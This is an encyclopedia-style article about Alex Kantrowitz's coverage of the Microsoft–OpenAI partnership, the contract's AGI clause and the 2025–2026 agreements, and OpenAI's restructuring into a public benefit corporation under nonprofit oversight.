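# Alex Kantrowitz's coverage of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership and OpenAI's restructuring

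## Kantrowitz, Big Technology and the agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI

Alex Kantrowitz is an American technology journalist and the founder of Big Technology, a newsletter and podcast about the largest technology companies. Since 2023 he has covered the strained partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He has also covered OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI used to be a laboratory controlled by a nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. In 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The two stories are closely linked because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the old structure, and OpenAI could not easily replace it without a new agreement with Microsoft.

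Before becoming a journalist, Kantrowitz bought digital ads for New York City's Economic Development Corporation and sold ad-tech software, according to Roush (2020), in *Q&A*. He then covered marketing technology for the trade magazine Ad Age and later became a senior technology reporter at BuzzFeed News. His book *Always Day One*, about how the big technology companies try to stay on top, came out in April 2020, according to Penguin Random House's *Alex Kantrowitz*. That same year he left BuzzFeed to publish on his own through Substack, a newsletter platform. He is also a contributor to the business channel CNBC. He had more than 100,000 newsletter subscribers and tens of thousands of podcast listeners, according to The Human Voice with Bob Hutchins, a podcast that had him as a guest.

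Kantrowitz's newsletter carries his own reporting and analysis, along with some pieces by other writers. On the Big Technology Podcast, he reviews the week's news every Friday with Ranjan Roy, who co-founded the newsletter Margins. M.G. Siegler, a former venture investor who writes the newsletter Spyglass, joins once a month for a longer discussion. The other episodes are interviews, often with executives and researchers from the companies Kantrowitz covers. Roy and Siegler have firm opinions of their own, so a prediction made on the podcast is not necessarily Kantrowitz's.

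### What each side wanted

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Training larger models soon cost more than donations could cover, so in March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" arm, a for-profit company that limited investors' returns and remained under the control of the nonprofit's board. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

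Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later, in July 2019. OpenAI's announcement of the deal was fairly frank about the reasoning, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes in a useful history of the contract, Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI needed a lot of capital for compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The obvious way to earn it was to build a product, but that would have meant "changing our focus". So OpenAI would license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it. (ChatGPT, very much a product, arrived a little over three years later.)

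Microsoft got the right to build OpenAI's models into its own software and to sell access to them through Azure, its cloud-computing business. OpenAI also became a very large Azure customer, so much of what Microsoft spent on OpenAI came back as revenue. Microsoft's investment grew in stages to the $13 billion cited in most coverage. That figure includes money Microsoft had committed but not yet paid. Its annual report for the year to June 2026 gives total funding commitments of $13.0 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion.

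Microsoft's investment did not give it a vote on the nonprofit's board. On 17 November 2023 that board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within three days Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered Altman a new research group to run, and most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Altman returned to his job within the week, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Microsoft had a great deal of informal power over OpenAI despite its lack of a formal say, and both companies had reason to want clearer terms.

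### The AGI clause

The strangest of the existing terms was the clause on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that matches people across most valuable work. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit existed to make AGI benefit everyone, so it did not want to sign AGI over to one company in advance. But someone had to decide when AGI had arrived, and the clause's history is mostly about changes in who would make that decision.

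In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI referred to licensing its "pre-AGI technologies", which implied that later ones fell outside the deal. The public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That works as a statement of purpose, but, as Willison points out, it is not concrete enough for a contract because it does not specify which humans, which work, or how to measure the comparison. By 2023, OpenAI's public account of its structure left the nonprofit's board to decide whether AGI had been reached, so OpenAI could in principle end Microsoft's rights by its own judgment.

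In a 2023 passage that Willison reprints, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board announcing that it had built AGI, handing investors a cheque for their capped return and saying goodbye. The investors protest but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to these terms. Levine was joking, but he described the mechanism accurately. The cap limited how much investors could receive, the AGI clause limited how long Microsoft could use the technology, and the same board controlled both.

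The companies' 2023 agreement apparently gave Microsoft some protection against that. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, under its capped-profit structure, or about $100 billion. OpenAI therefore could not cut Microsoft off until it had such systems.

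A profit threshold is an odd way to define intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from software that falls well short of the Charter's description, or build a system that fits the description and earn very little from it. The threshold is easier to defend as a contract term, because disputes about profits are easier to resolve than disputes about general intelligence. But the reported test depended on the *ability* to generate the money, so it still required a forecast.

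The next version of the agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced with its restructuring on 28 October 2025, still let OpenAI declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. The announcement named no panel members and gave no method for choosing them and no definition of AGI for them to apply. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the $100 billion test survived.

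The October agreement also reduced the consequences of a finding of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so verification by the panel would no longer shut Microsoft out of the technology. Verification would still end the exclusivity of Microsoft's rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Those methods did not include model weights, model architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, all of which Microsoft kept.

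OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon on 27 February 2026. The same day, it said in a joint statement with Microsoft that nothing between the two companies had changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it (OpenAI, 2026). Their amended agreement of 27 April removed that clause. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced in nearly identical texts that, under the new terms, the revenue share would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

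That phrase is the only public evidence from the companies themselves that the AGI clause is gone, since neither announcement mentions AGI. Willison took it to mean that the clause was dead, "as far as I can tell". Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called it an apparent reference to the clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the clause's removal without qualification. They are surely right about the commercial terms, since exclusivity has ended whether or not AGI arrives and the payments now have a fixed end date. Microsoft's access to research methods is less clear. Under the October terms it depended partly on the panel's verdict, and the April announcements do not address it.

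### The two agreements side by side

| Term | 28 October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API products on Azure only, except to US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
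| Microsoft's right of first refusal on new computing contracts | Ended | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | A further $250 billion | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's stake | Roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion | "Major shareholder", no figure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI, spread over a longer period | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
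| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Continued | Ended |

The rows on cloud computing cover where OpenAI buys its computing power and where customers can buy OpenAI's models. Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI's computing purchases well before its control over where the models were sold. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal instead, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it any new computing contract before going to a rival. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, leaving OpenAI free to buy computing power from any provider, in the same agreement in which OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

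Most businesses reach OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model, and the October terms kept API products on Azure. The February statement was an attempt to fit the Amazon partnership within that rule. Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests, and even calls that came out of the Amazon collaboration would run on Microsoft's machines. The arrangement is awkward because Amazon's customers would be served from a competitor's data centres. It also left unclear what would happen with services that do keep a memory, which AI agents generally need for long tasks.

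The arrangement lasted two months. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the immediate trigger for the April negotiations was OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon Web Services, which Microsoft feared would breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly settled the changes between themselves over several weeks. The new terms let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, but new products reach Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need.

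Other October terms drew less notice. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as far above the scale of the leading systems at the time. Microsoft got no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, and OpenAI was allowed to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as long as they met certain capability criteria.

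Microsoft's ownership share has been shrinking as OpenAI raises money from others. Microsoft held 32.5 percent of the for-profit company excluding the funding rounds shortly before the restructuring, and roughly 27 percent including them. Its annual report for the year to June 2026 puts the figure at about 25 percent. All three percentages are on an "as-converted" basis, which treats every instrument that could become ordinary shares as if it already had. Microsoft still recorded $6.5 billion of net gains on its OpenAI investment that year, mainly an accounting gain from the restructuring, after a net loss of $4.8 billion the year before.

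Until April, OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned from certain sales of OpenAI's technology. Since then, only OpenAI has paid. The companies did not publish the cap on OpenAI's payments, but in May The Information put it at $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters repeated the figure in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) but said it could not immediately verify it. A cap of $38 billion would equal 20 percent of $190 billion in revenue. A known maximum would help OpenAI with prospective shareholders, since the company was working towards a public offering.

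Microsoft gave up exclusivity and accepted a cap on its share, and in return no declaration by OpenAI or verdict from a panel can stop the payments early. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, or about $6 billion a quarter. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's filing that the figure was $10 billion in the next quarter. That was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Neither company appears to have announced any further amendment between April and early December 2026.

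## Commentary and interviews on the partnership as events unfolded

Shortly before OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, Sam Altman said that he and Satya Nadella were "nowhere near the frenemy territory". Fortune (2024) repeated the remark six months later in an article on whether the two companies had since become frenemies. Kantrowitz covered the partnership throughout, as the relationship changed. In a newsletter post from the week of the firing, he made forecasts specific enough to check. His podcast episodes are harder to use because the published notes mostly list the questions he and his co-hosts discussed, without the answers.

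### The November 2023 forecasts

On 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI fired Sam Altman, Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Kantrowitz responded with eight quick thoughts in Big Technology's *Sam Altman To Microsoft*. He expected the loss of staff to hamper OpenAI, its customers to stop relying on one model maker, and Microsoft to come out far ahead. He wrote that the craziest weekend in recent tech memory was over unless, "somehow, Altman still returns to OpenAI", which Altman did within days.

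Kantrowitz thought dozens of OpenAI employees or more would follow Altman to Microsoft, and he noted that over 500 of about 700 were threatening to leave. Altman's return to OpenAI undid that forecast almost at once. Kantrowitz had named Jakub Pachocki, who led the work on GPT-4, as one of those already leaving, but Pachocki stayed and later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Calling the forecast simply wrong would be a bit unfair, since it depended on Altman moving to Microsoft, which never happened. But the employees made their threat to get Altman back, and Kantrowitz treated it mainly as a measure of how many people OpenAI would lose. In June 2026, he told the audience at a conference he hosted that ChatGPT had a billion active users and that OpenAI had raised $122 billion, according to the transcript of *Big Technology AI Summit (full)* (2026).

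Kantrowitz's forecast about customers has held up much better. He expected anyone building on OpenAI's models to start asking how to make their products work with any model, including those of its rival Anthropic. At the same June 2026 conference, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the document-storage company Box, described roughly that practice, in which an expensive model directs and reviews the work and cheaper models do much of the work in between. Levie said software companies would benefit from choosing among models this way because of the cost of running them, the quality of open-source models, and regulation. In 2023 Kantrowitz had given a different reason, OpenAI's corporate instability.

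Still, Kantrowitz's worry about businesses that relied on OpenAI alone applied that week to businesses that relied on Anthropic alone. The US government had just placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, and Kantrowitz mentioned on stage that JPMorgan had told its users in Hong Kong that they could no longer use Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

"Microsoft Wins Big" is the hardest of the forecasts to judge. Kantrowitz reasoned that Altman would now report to Nadella "without a non-profit arm telling him what to do", have all the Azure computing power he wanted, and train models that Microsoft could build into its products more smoothly. None of that happened, but Microsoft has still done very well out of OpenAI. Its $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter after June 2026 was not far short of the $11.9 billion it had paid in since 2019, though that revenue is before the expense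 of supplying computing power. Microsoft earned that money because OpenAI survived as a separate company and kept growing, which is close to the opposite of what Kantrowitz expected.

Kantrowitz returned to the subject that week with Axios business editor Dan Primack on the Big Technology Podcast episode *Sam Altman To Microsoft, OpenAI In Flux*. The episode notes are more careful than the newsletter post, calling Altman's move to Microsoft "apparent" and listing whether he would stay there among the topics.

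### Microsoft builds its own models

The firing also gave Microsoft a reason to depend less on OpenAI. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, Microsoft reconsidered investing more afterward, and its hesitation strained relations while OpenAI was looking for more money and computing power. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, from the start-up Inflection AI to run its consumer AI work. The Information reported that Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million while hiring most of its 70 staff. Siegler excerpts that report in Spyglass' *Microsoft & OpenAI*, an index of his posts on the partnership.

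Suleyman has since connected the change of policy to the firing himself. In the interview *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he said that OpenAI's "board issue" had triggered Microsoft's move towards building world-class models of its own. He expected superintelligence to be the most valuable technology of all time, and said Microsoft could not be "structurally dependent on a third party" for it in the long run. This is awkward for Kantrowitz's 2023 reading. Where he saw a big win for Microsoft, its own AI chief later saw the moment when its dependence became a problem. (Suleyman's job exists because of that dependence, so he is not a neutral witness.)

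The contract with OpenAI slowed the effort. Bloomberg (2025) reported in December that the contract's terms had limited what Suleyman could attempt until the companies revised them in October 2025. Microsoft could still build some models of its own under the old terms, and it released a language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. The revised terms let it pursue AGI openly, and by 2026 it was building frontier models alongside those it licensed.

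Suleyman spoke of becoming self-sufficient over five to ten years. Microsoft has time to do this because its licence to OpenAI's models lasts through 2032. In the meantime, it has also turned to Anthropic. In the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, the interviewer wrote that he could find no documentation for using Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft product, with anything other than Anthropic's models. Microsoft seems to have taken Kantrowitz's advice to customers not to rely on one model maker, at least across its product range as a whole.

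Kantrowitz has also interviewed Suleyman for the Big Technology Podcast. They discussed Microsoft's data-centre plans, its relationship with OpenAI and when AGI might arrive, although most of the episode's listed topics concern memory and personality in AI companions.

### The threatened antitrust complaint

By mid-2025 the companies' dispute had reached the press. On 16 June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to review the contract. Four days later, Kantrowitz and Roy discussed the dispute in the Big Technology Podcast episode *OpenAI and Microsoft Tension Boils, Amazon’s Job Automation, Zuck’s Spending Spree*. Their topics included whether Microsoft was being anticompetitive, how much OpenAI owed it, and who held the power. As usual on Fridays, they were discussing other reporters'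 scoops, and the published topics do not show what either of them concluded.

OpenAI had a plausible grievance, since it could sell its API only through Azure. But it had agreed to those terms in return for money and computing power it badly needed. Britain's competition regulator had also decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. OpenAI never publicly took the reported complaint to regulators, and the companies negotiated an end to exclusivity ten months later.

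OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are easier to estimate. Earlier that June, OpenAI had said its recurring revenue was running at $10 billion a year. At the 20 percent rate then in force, Microsoft's share would have been around $2 billion a year and would have grown with every new ChatGPT subscription. Microsoft had said in January of that year that the arrangement would run through 2030. The amount was manageable, but a claim on a fifth of revenue for another five years would seriously concern anyone thinking of buying OpenAI's shares.

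Neither company clearly had more power, because each could block something the other wanted. OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's consent, and it was short of time, since SoftBank could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of the year. Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models for its most important new products, and OpenAI could create problems for Microsoft with regulators or over the AGI clause. The two companies were also competing for business customers. The 20 June episode also covered OpenAI's discounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, which many companies compare with Microsoft's Copilot.

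Siegler's headlines show how quickly the mood changed. In June 2025 he wrote that the two companies "Risk Open War". In September he wrote that they had "Tentatively" agreed to agree, and in October that OpenAI had got what it wanted and Microsoft had got its stake. These are Siegler's judgments, not Kantrowitz's, but they suggest that a leak during a negotiation may be a poor guide to how it will end. OpenAI's executives had an obvious reason to let Microsoft know that they were considering a complaint.

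### Compute and the April 2026 terms

Kantrowitz's 1 April 2026 interview with Brockman helps explain why OpenAI wanted more suppliers. OpenAI was closing its video-generation product to concentrate on a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT, coding and a web browser. Kantrowitz said that to outsiders like himself, OpenAI seemed to be winning with consumers and was now moving its resources elsewhere, and he asked what was going on.

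Brockman's answer was largely about compute, according to the transcript in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026). He said OpenAI had two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that could carry out hard tasks, and lacked enough computing power even for those. Video generation used a different kind of model from the GPT series, so keeping it meant maintaining a second line of research. Brockman also recalled that when he and his team discussed how much compute to buy after ChatGPT's launch, his answer was "all of it".

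A company that wants all the compute it can get is unlikely to be happy with one supplier. According to StationLM's summary of the interview, AI companies now commit to large purchases 18 to 24 months ahead, so even a short delay over a partner's consent can matter. Brockman's claims about demand call for some caution, because he was raising and spending enormous sums and would naturally describe demand as unlimited. Kantrowitz pressed him at the June conference, asking whether he ever wondered if OpenAI might be unable to pay all the money back, and how the finances would work if prices fell. Brockman maintained that compute would stay scarce.

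The reporters Kantrowitz brought on stage that day were more sceptical about how much of it would get built. He asked them about headlines suggesting that only about half of the planned AI data centres were under construction. Anissa Gardizy, who covered AI infrastructure for The Information, found the figure believable. She singled out OpenAI's announcements of projects as large as 10 gigawatts, and did not expect that much capacity within the next couple of years.

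Kantrowitz discussed the amended Microsoft agreement with Siegler on 5 May, eight days after the companies announced it. According to the notes to Big Technology Podcast's *Did Apple Get AI Spending Right?*, they covered the end of the AGI clause, whether Microsoft should have agreed to let OpenAI work with Amazon, and the state of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with SoftBank and Oracle. Kantrowitz returned to the subject on the podcast on 15 May, discussing whether Microsoft had handled the deal well.

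Microsoft probably did not have a very attractive alternative, though the question about Amazon suggests it had a free choice. Holding OpenAI to the Azure contract might have led to a legal fight with one of Microsoft's largest customers, which was preparing to go public and was about a quarter owned by Microsoft. Winning would have hurt the value of that stake. Microsoft had also worried about Amazon before. StationLM's *The Unlikely Anthropic & SpaceX Marriage, OpenAI Trial Revelations* reports that Microsoft executives' emails, which came out at the Musk trial, mention Amazon as a place OpenAI might go if the partnership failed. Kantrowitz and Roy discussed the emails on 8 May.

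### OpenAI's trouble with partners

By June 2026 Kantrowitz was treating Microsoft and OpenAI as competitors. At the conference he asked Brockman whether it was "weird to be competing with Microsoft now", then asked how it felt to hear a particular argument from Nadella. Brockman replied that models had not become commodities and that there was value at every layer of the business, according to the summary published with the *Big Technology AI Summit (full)* transcript. This matters more to OpenAI than to Microsoft because, if models become interchangeable, a cloud company can sell whichever is cheapest, while OpenAI loses much of its pricing power.

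On the infrastructure panel, Kantrowitz asked whether the AI industry was separating into two poles, with Nvidia and OpenAI at one and Anthropic, Google and Amazon at the other. Gardizy disagreed about OpenAI, saying it was buying chips from other companies, such as Cerebras, and designing its own because Nvidia's were so expensive. Amazon does not fit neatly either, since it had become OpenAI's partner in February. The April agreement had loosened these alliances, and the two-pole picture better describes who had invested in whom a few years earlier.

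In July, Kantrowitz and Roy spent part of an episode on "OpenAI's Partner Trouble", a phrase from its title, prompted by a lawsuit by Apple. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, a newsletter from the same period, mentions reports that Apple had sent legal letters to dozens of its former employees who now worked at OpenAI. The episode notes, which appear in the newsletter and on the Big Technology Podcast page, refer to "OpenAI's boneheaded espionage" and include the question of why OpenAI struggles to maintain good relationships with partners. The espionage phrase is unusually strong for show notes and presents what was then an allegation in a lawsuit as settled.

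Apple added ChatGPT to its devices in 2024 and was briefly due to have a role in OpenAI's boardroom. According to Siegler's index, the boardroom arrangement fell through that summer, and Microsoft gave up its own role. Apple then declined to invest in OpenAI. By June 2026, as Levie remarked at the conference, Apple was using Google's Gemini model for its improved assistant.

OpenAI's conduct may partly explain the friction, but its plans would cause friction even if it behaved impeccably. Brockman described the super app to Kantrowitz as a single app that people could ask to do anything on their computer. Such an app has to work through other companies' software while taking over those companies' relationship with the user. At the conference, Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether existing apps would resist, since ChatGPT would be truly useful only if they did not block it. Microsoft and Apple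 have more to lose than most companies because they both sell operating systems.

Asking why OpenAI cannot keep its partners happy overlooks that Microsoft also contributed to the bad feeling. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, Suleyman was frustrated by what he saw as OpenAI's slow delivery of new technology, and Microsoft engineers reportedly downloaded important OpenAI software without following the agreed procedures.

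### AGI before and after the clause

Kantrowitz's interviews also record how OpenAI's leaders talked about AGI while the term still had contractual force. In December 2025 Altman told him that the term was so poorly defined that AGI had arguably already gone by, and suggested agreeing on a definition of superintelligence instead. On 1 April 2026 Brockman was more definite, saying OpenAI had "line of sight" to AGI and would have it within a couple of years. He said it would be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but would handle almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer.

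That test is narrower than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which refers to most economically valuable work and so includes much that isn't done at a computer. Kantrowitz told Brockman that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said the system that felt closest to AGI was Nano Banana, Google's image generator, because making a convincing picture requires some grasp of how objects interact. Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on its GPT models. "Absolutely", Brockman said, but he added that a company in this field has to choose. The leading developers did not share a definition of AGI, so an expert panel asked to verify it under the October 2025 agreement would have had to choose among several.

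If Brockman's forecast for the next couple of years was right, the October terms could have ended Microsoft's revenue share by about 2028. The April agreement, announced 26 days after the interview, removed that possibility, so when Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, his statement could not stop the payments.

This is the best argument that Microsoft handled the deal well, especially as the exclusivity it gave up in exchange was already hard to enforce. But Brockman might have been more careful with the word while it could still start a dispute with Microsoft, and a panel might have disagreed with him. The April interview also doesn't show whether his forecast affected the new terms.

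## The October 2025 restructuring: Kantrowitz's reading and the legal record

Kantrowitz and Roy discussed OpenAI's conversion on the Big Technology Podcast on 31 October 2025, three days after the company completed it. According to the episode's timestamped topic list, they began with just under six minutes on the conversion and "why this is big news". They spent the next seven minutes on Microsoft's side of the deal, including what the list calls Nadella's "wise" manoeuvre and Microsoft's wish to have every AI model on Azure. After a couple of minutes on whether AGI was dead, they spent more than 13 minutes on the idea that OpenAI had "become Facebook, kinda" and on OpenAI employees who said they didn't want to be "engagement farmers".

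The list gives headings without naming speakers, so "wise" could be Kantrowitz's word or Roy's. The stake and long licence Microsoft received make the word easy to defend.

"Is AGI dead?" is harder to interpret. OpenAI had not given up on AGI as a goal, and the same episode covered Altman's plans for the next three years and for automated AI researchers. But AGI had lost most of its special legal status. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest advocates, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the new structure contains no such reservation.

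The Facebook comparison probably came from The Information's *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era*. According to Parekh's excerpt in *AI*, the article reported that OpenAI had about 630 former Meta employees, roughly a fifth of its staff, and that some of its recent strategies resembled the ones Meta had used to grow. Presumably the worry was that a company with ordinary shareholders would design its products to hold people's attention.

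Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast had followed the conversion for over a year by then. Roy joined him on *OpenAI’s Crazy Week, Meta’s New Orion AR Glasses, MKBHD’s Wallpaper App* (2024) to discuss Altman's compensation and whether the reported change would be good for OpenAI. *OpenAI’s $6.6 Billion Fundraise, Meta’s Quiet Election, Imaginary AI Friends* noted that investors in that round could get their money back if OpenAI failed to convert. Five days after the Facebook discussion, Siegler came on for *OpenAI’s IPO Plan, Deconstructing The AI Bet, Apple’s iPhone17 Revival* (2025) to discuss the newly opened route to a public offering and whether the market would tolerate years of heavy losses.

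These episode notes are mostly about money, competition and personalities. None has an entry for the attorneys general, the safety committee or the profit caps, though the hosts could easily have raised all three while explaining why the conversion was big news. OpenAI did little to draw attention to the state conditions, saying in its announcement only that talks with the attorneys general had led to "several changes". Rob Wiblin, who hosted *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the deal, thought the press had underreported the conditions as a result.

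### From the December plan to the October agreements

OpenAI set out its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit would no longer control the company, but would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's description of that work did not mention AI safety.

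OpenAI justified the plan mostly by its need for capital. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion. By late 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. It also complained that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, although the structure was largely intended to impose that restriction.

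Former insiders quickly objected. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, saw "red flags" in the plan and worried that a rich nonprofit on the side would leave the corporation free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in May, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions".

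The objections that mattered most came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the transaction, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. The December plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, leaving the business largely outside the powers both attorneys general have over charities.

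On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that ended nonprofit control. OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation and become a large shareholder in it. It credited the change to civic leaders and talks with the two attorneys general. The plan would still remove the profit caps. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who later co-wrote the Not For Private Gain statement, said the news did "not seem at all like a victory", according to Transformer's *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*. He had a point, because the announcement did not define "control", and the next five months of negotiation were largely about what it would mean.

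### What the nonprofit controls

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors. It can also remove them, and OpenAI's *Our structure* says it can replace them "at any time". But according to Not For Private Gain, the corporation's founding certificate also lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's own 26 percent stake makes such a vote difficult to win, though further share sales could dilute that stake.

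The most detailed public account of the promises is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October. Under it, the corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own rights. The notice requirement does not give California a veto, so the state would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court to stop a change it disliked.

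OpenAI made other promises that are easier to check:

- The corporation will publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware law does not otherwise require public benefit corporations to report publicly.
- Senior executives will be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.
- Most of the corporation's directors will be independent, although the corporation's own board decides who counts as independent.
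- Both headquarters will stay in California, subject to the boards' legal duties.
- The corporation will give the Foundation the staff time, research and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge.

The memorandum also requires the corporation to publish the OpenAI Charter, which includes a commitment to stop competing with and start assisting another project if it shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. The 80,000 Hours summary says this commitment "remains binding". That looks too strong, since the memorandum describes the Charter as the principles the corporation will use and does not specify when it would have to stop competing. Not For Private Gain valued the concession but noted that the commitment would have to be in the corporation's certificate to bind it legally, which it is not.

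### The safety committee

The Foundation's strongest day-to-day power over the business belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. California also required a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.

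On safety and security issues, the corporation's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Ordinary public benefit corporations have no such rule.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue. Suppose OpenAI's product team finds that a more flattering chatbot keeps people talking longer. The directors can weigh the extra revenue if they treat this as a product decision, but not if they treat it as a safety issue because some users might come to harm. So the Facebook comparison on Kantrowitz's podcast raises a legal question, whether or not the hosts had it in mind. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks "to teens and others", which suggests that at least some harms from product design count. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

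The committee's powers are also partly secret. The memorandum refers to a 15 September 2024 decision by the nonprofit's board that defined them, but OpenAI had not published that decision when Not For Private Gain wrote its statement in November 2025. The Foundation can change the committee's powers as long as it notifies California in advance.

In November 2025 the committee had four members, all part-time, and no permanent staff, according to 80,000 Hours. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against the original plan and co-wrote the Not For Private Gain statement, told Wiblin that relying on four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode". The job involves overseeing thousands of employees and possibly blocking a product worth billions. Whitmer thought the members a fairly good group but wanted them to have their own staff. That seems to me a good test of how serious the oversight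 is, because a committee that relies on the company for its technical analysis will have trouble challenging it.

### The profit caps and the Foundation's stake

The restructuring abolished the caps on investors' profits and the nonprofit's claim to all profits above them. All shareholders, including the Foundation, now own ordinary stock. The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. Altman argued in May 2025 that caps made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

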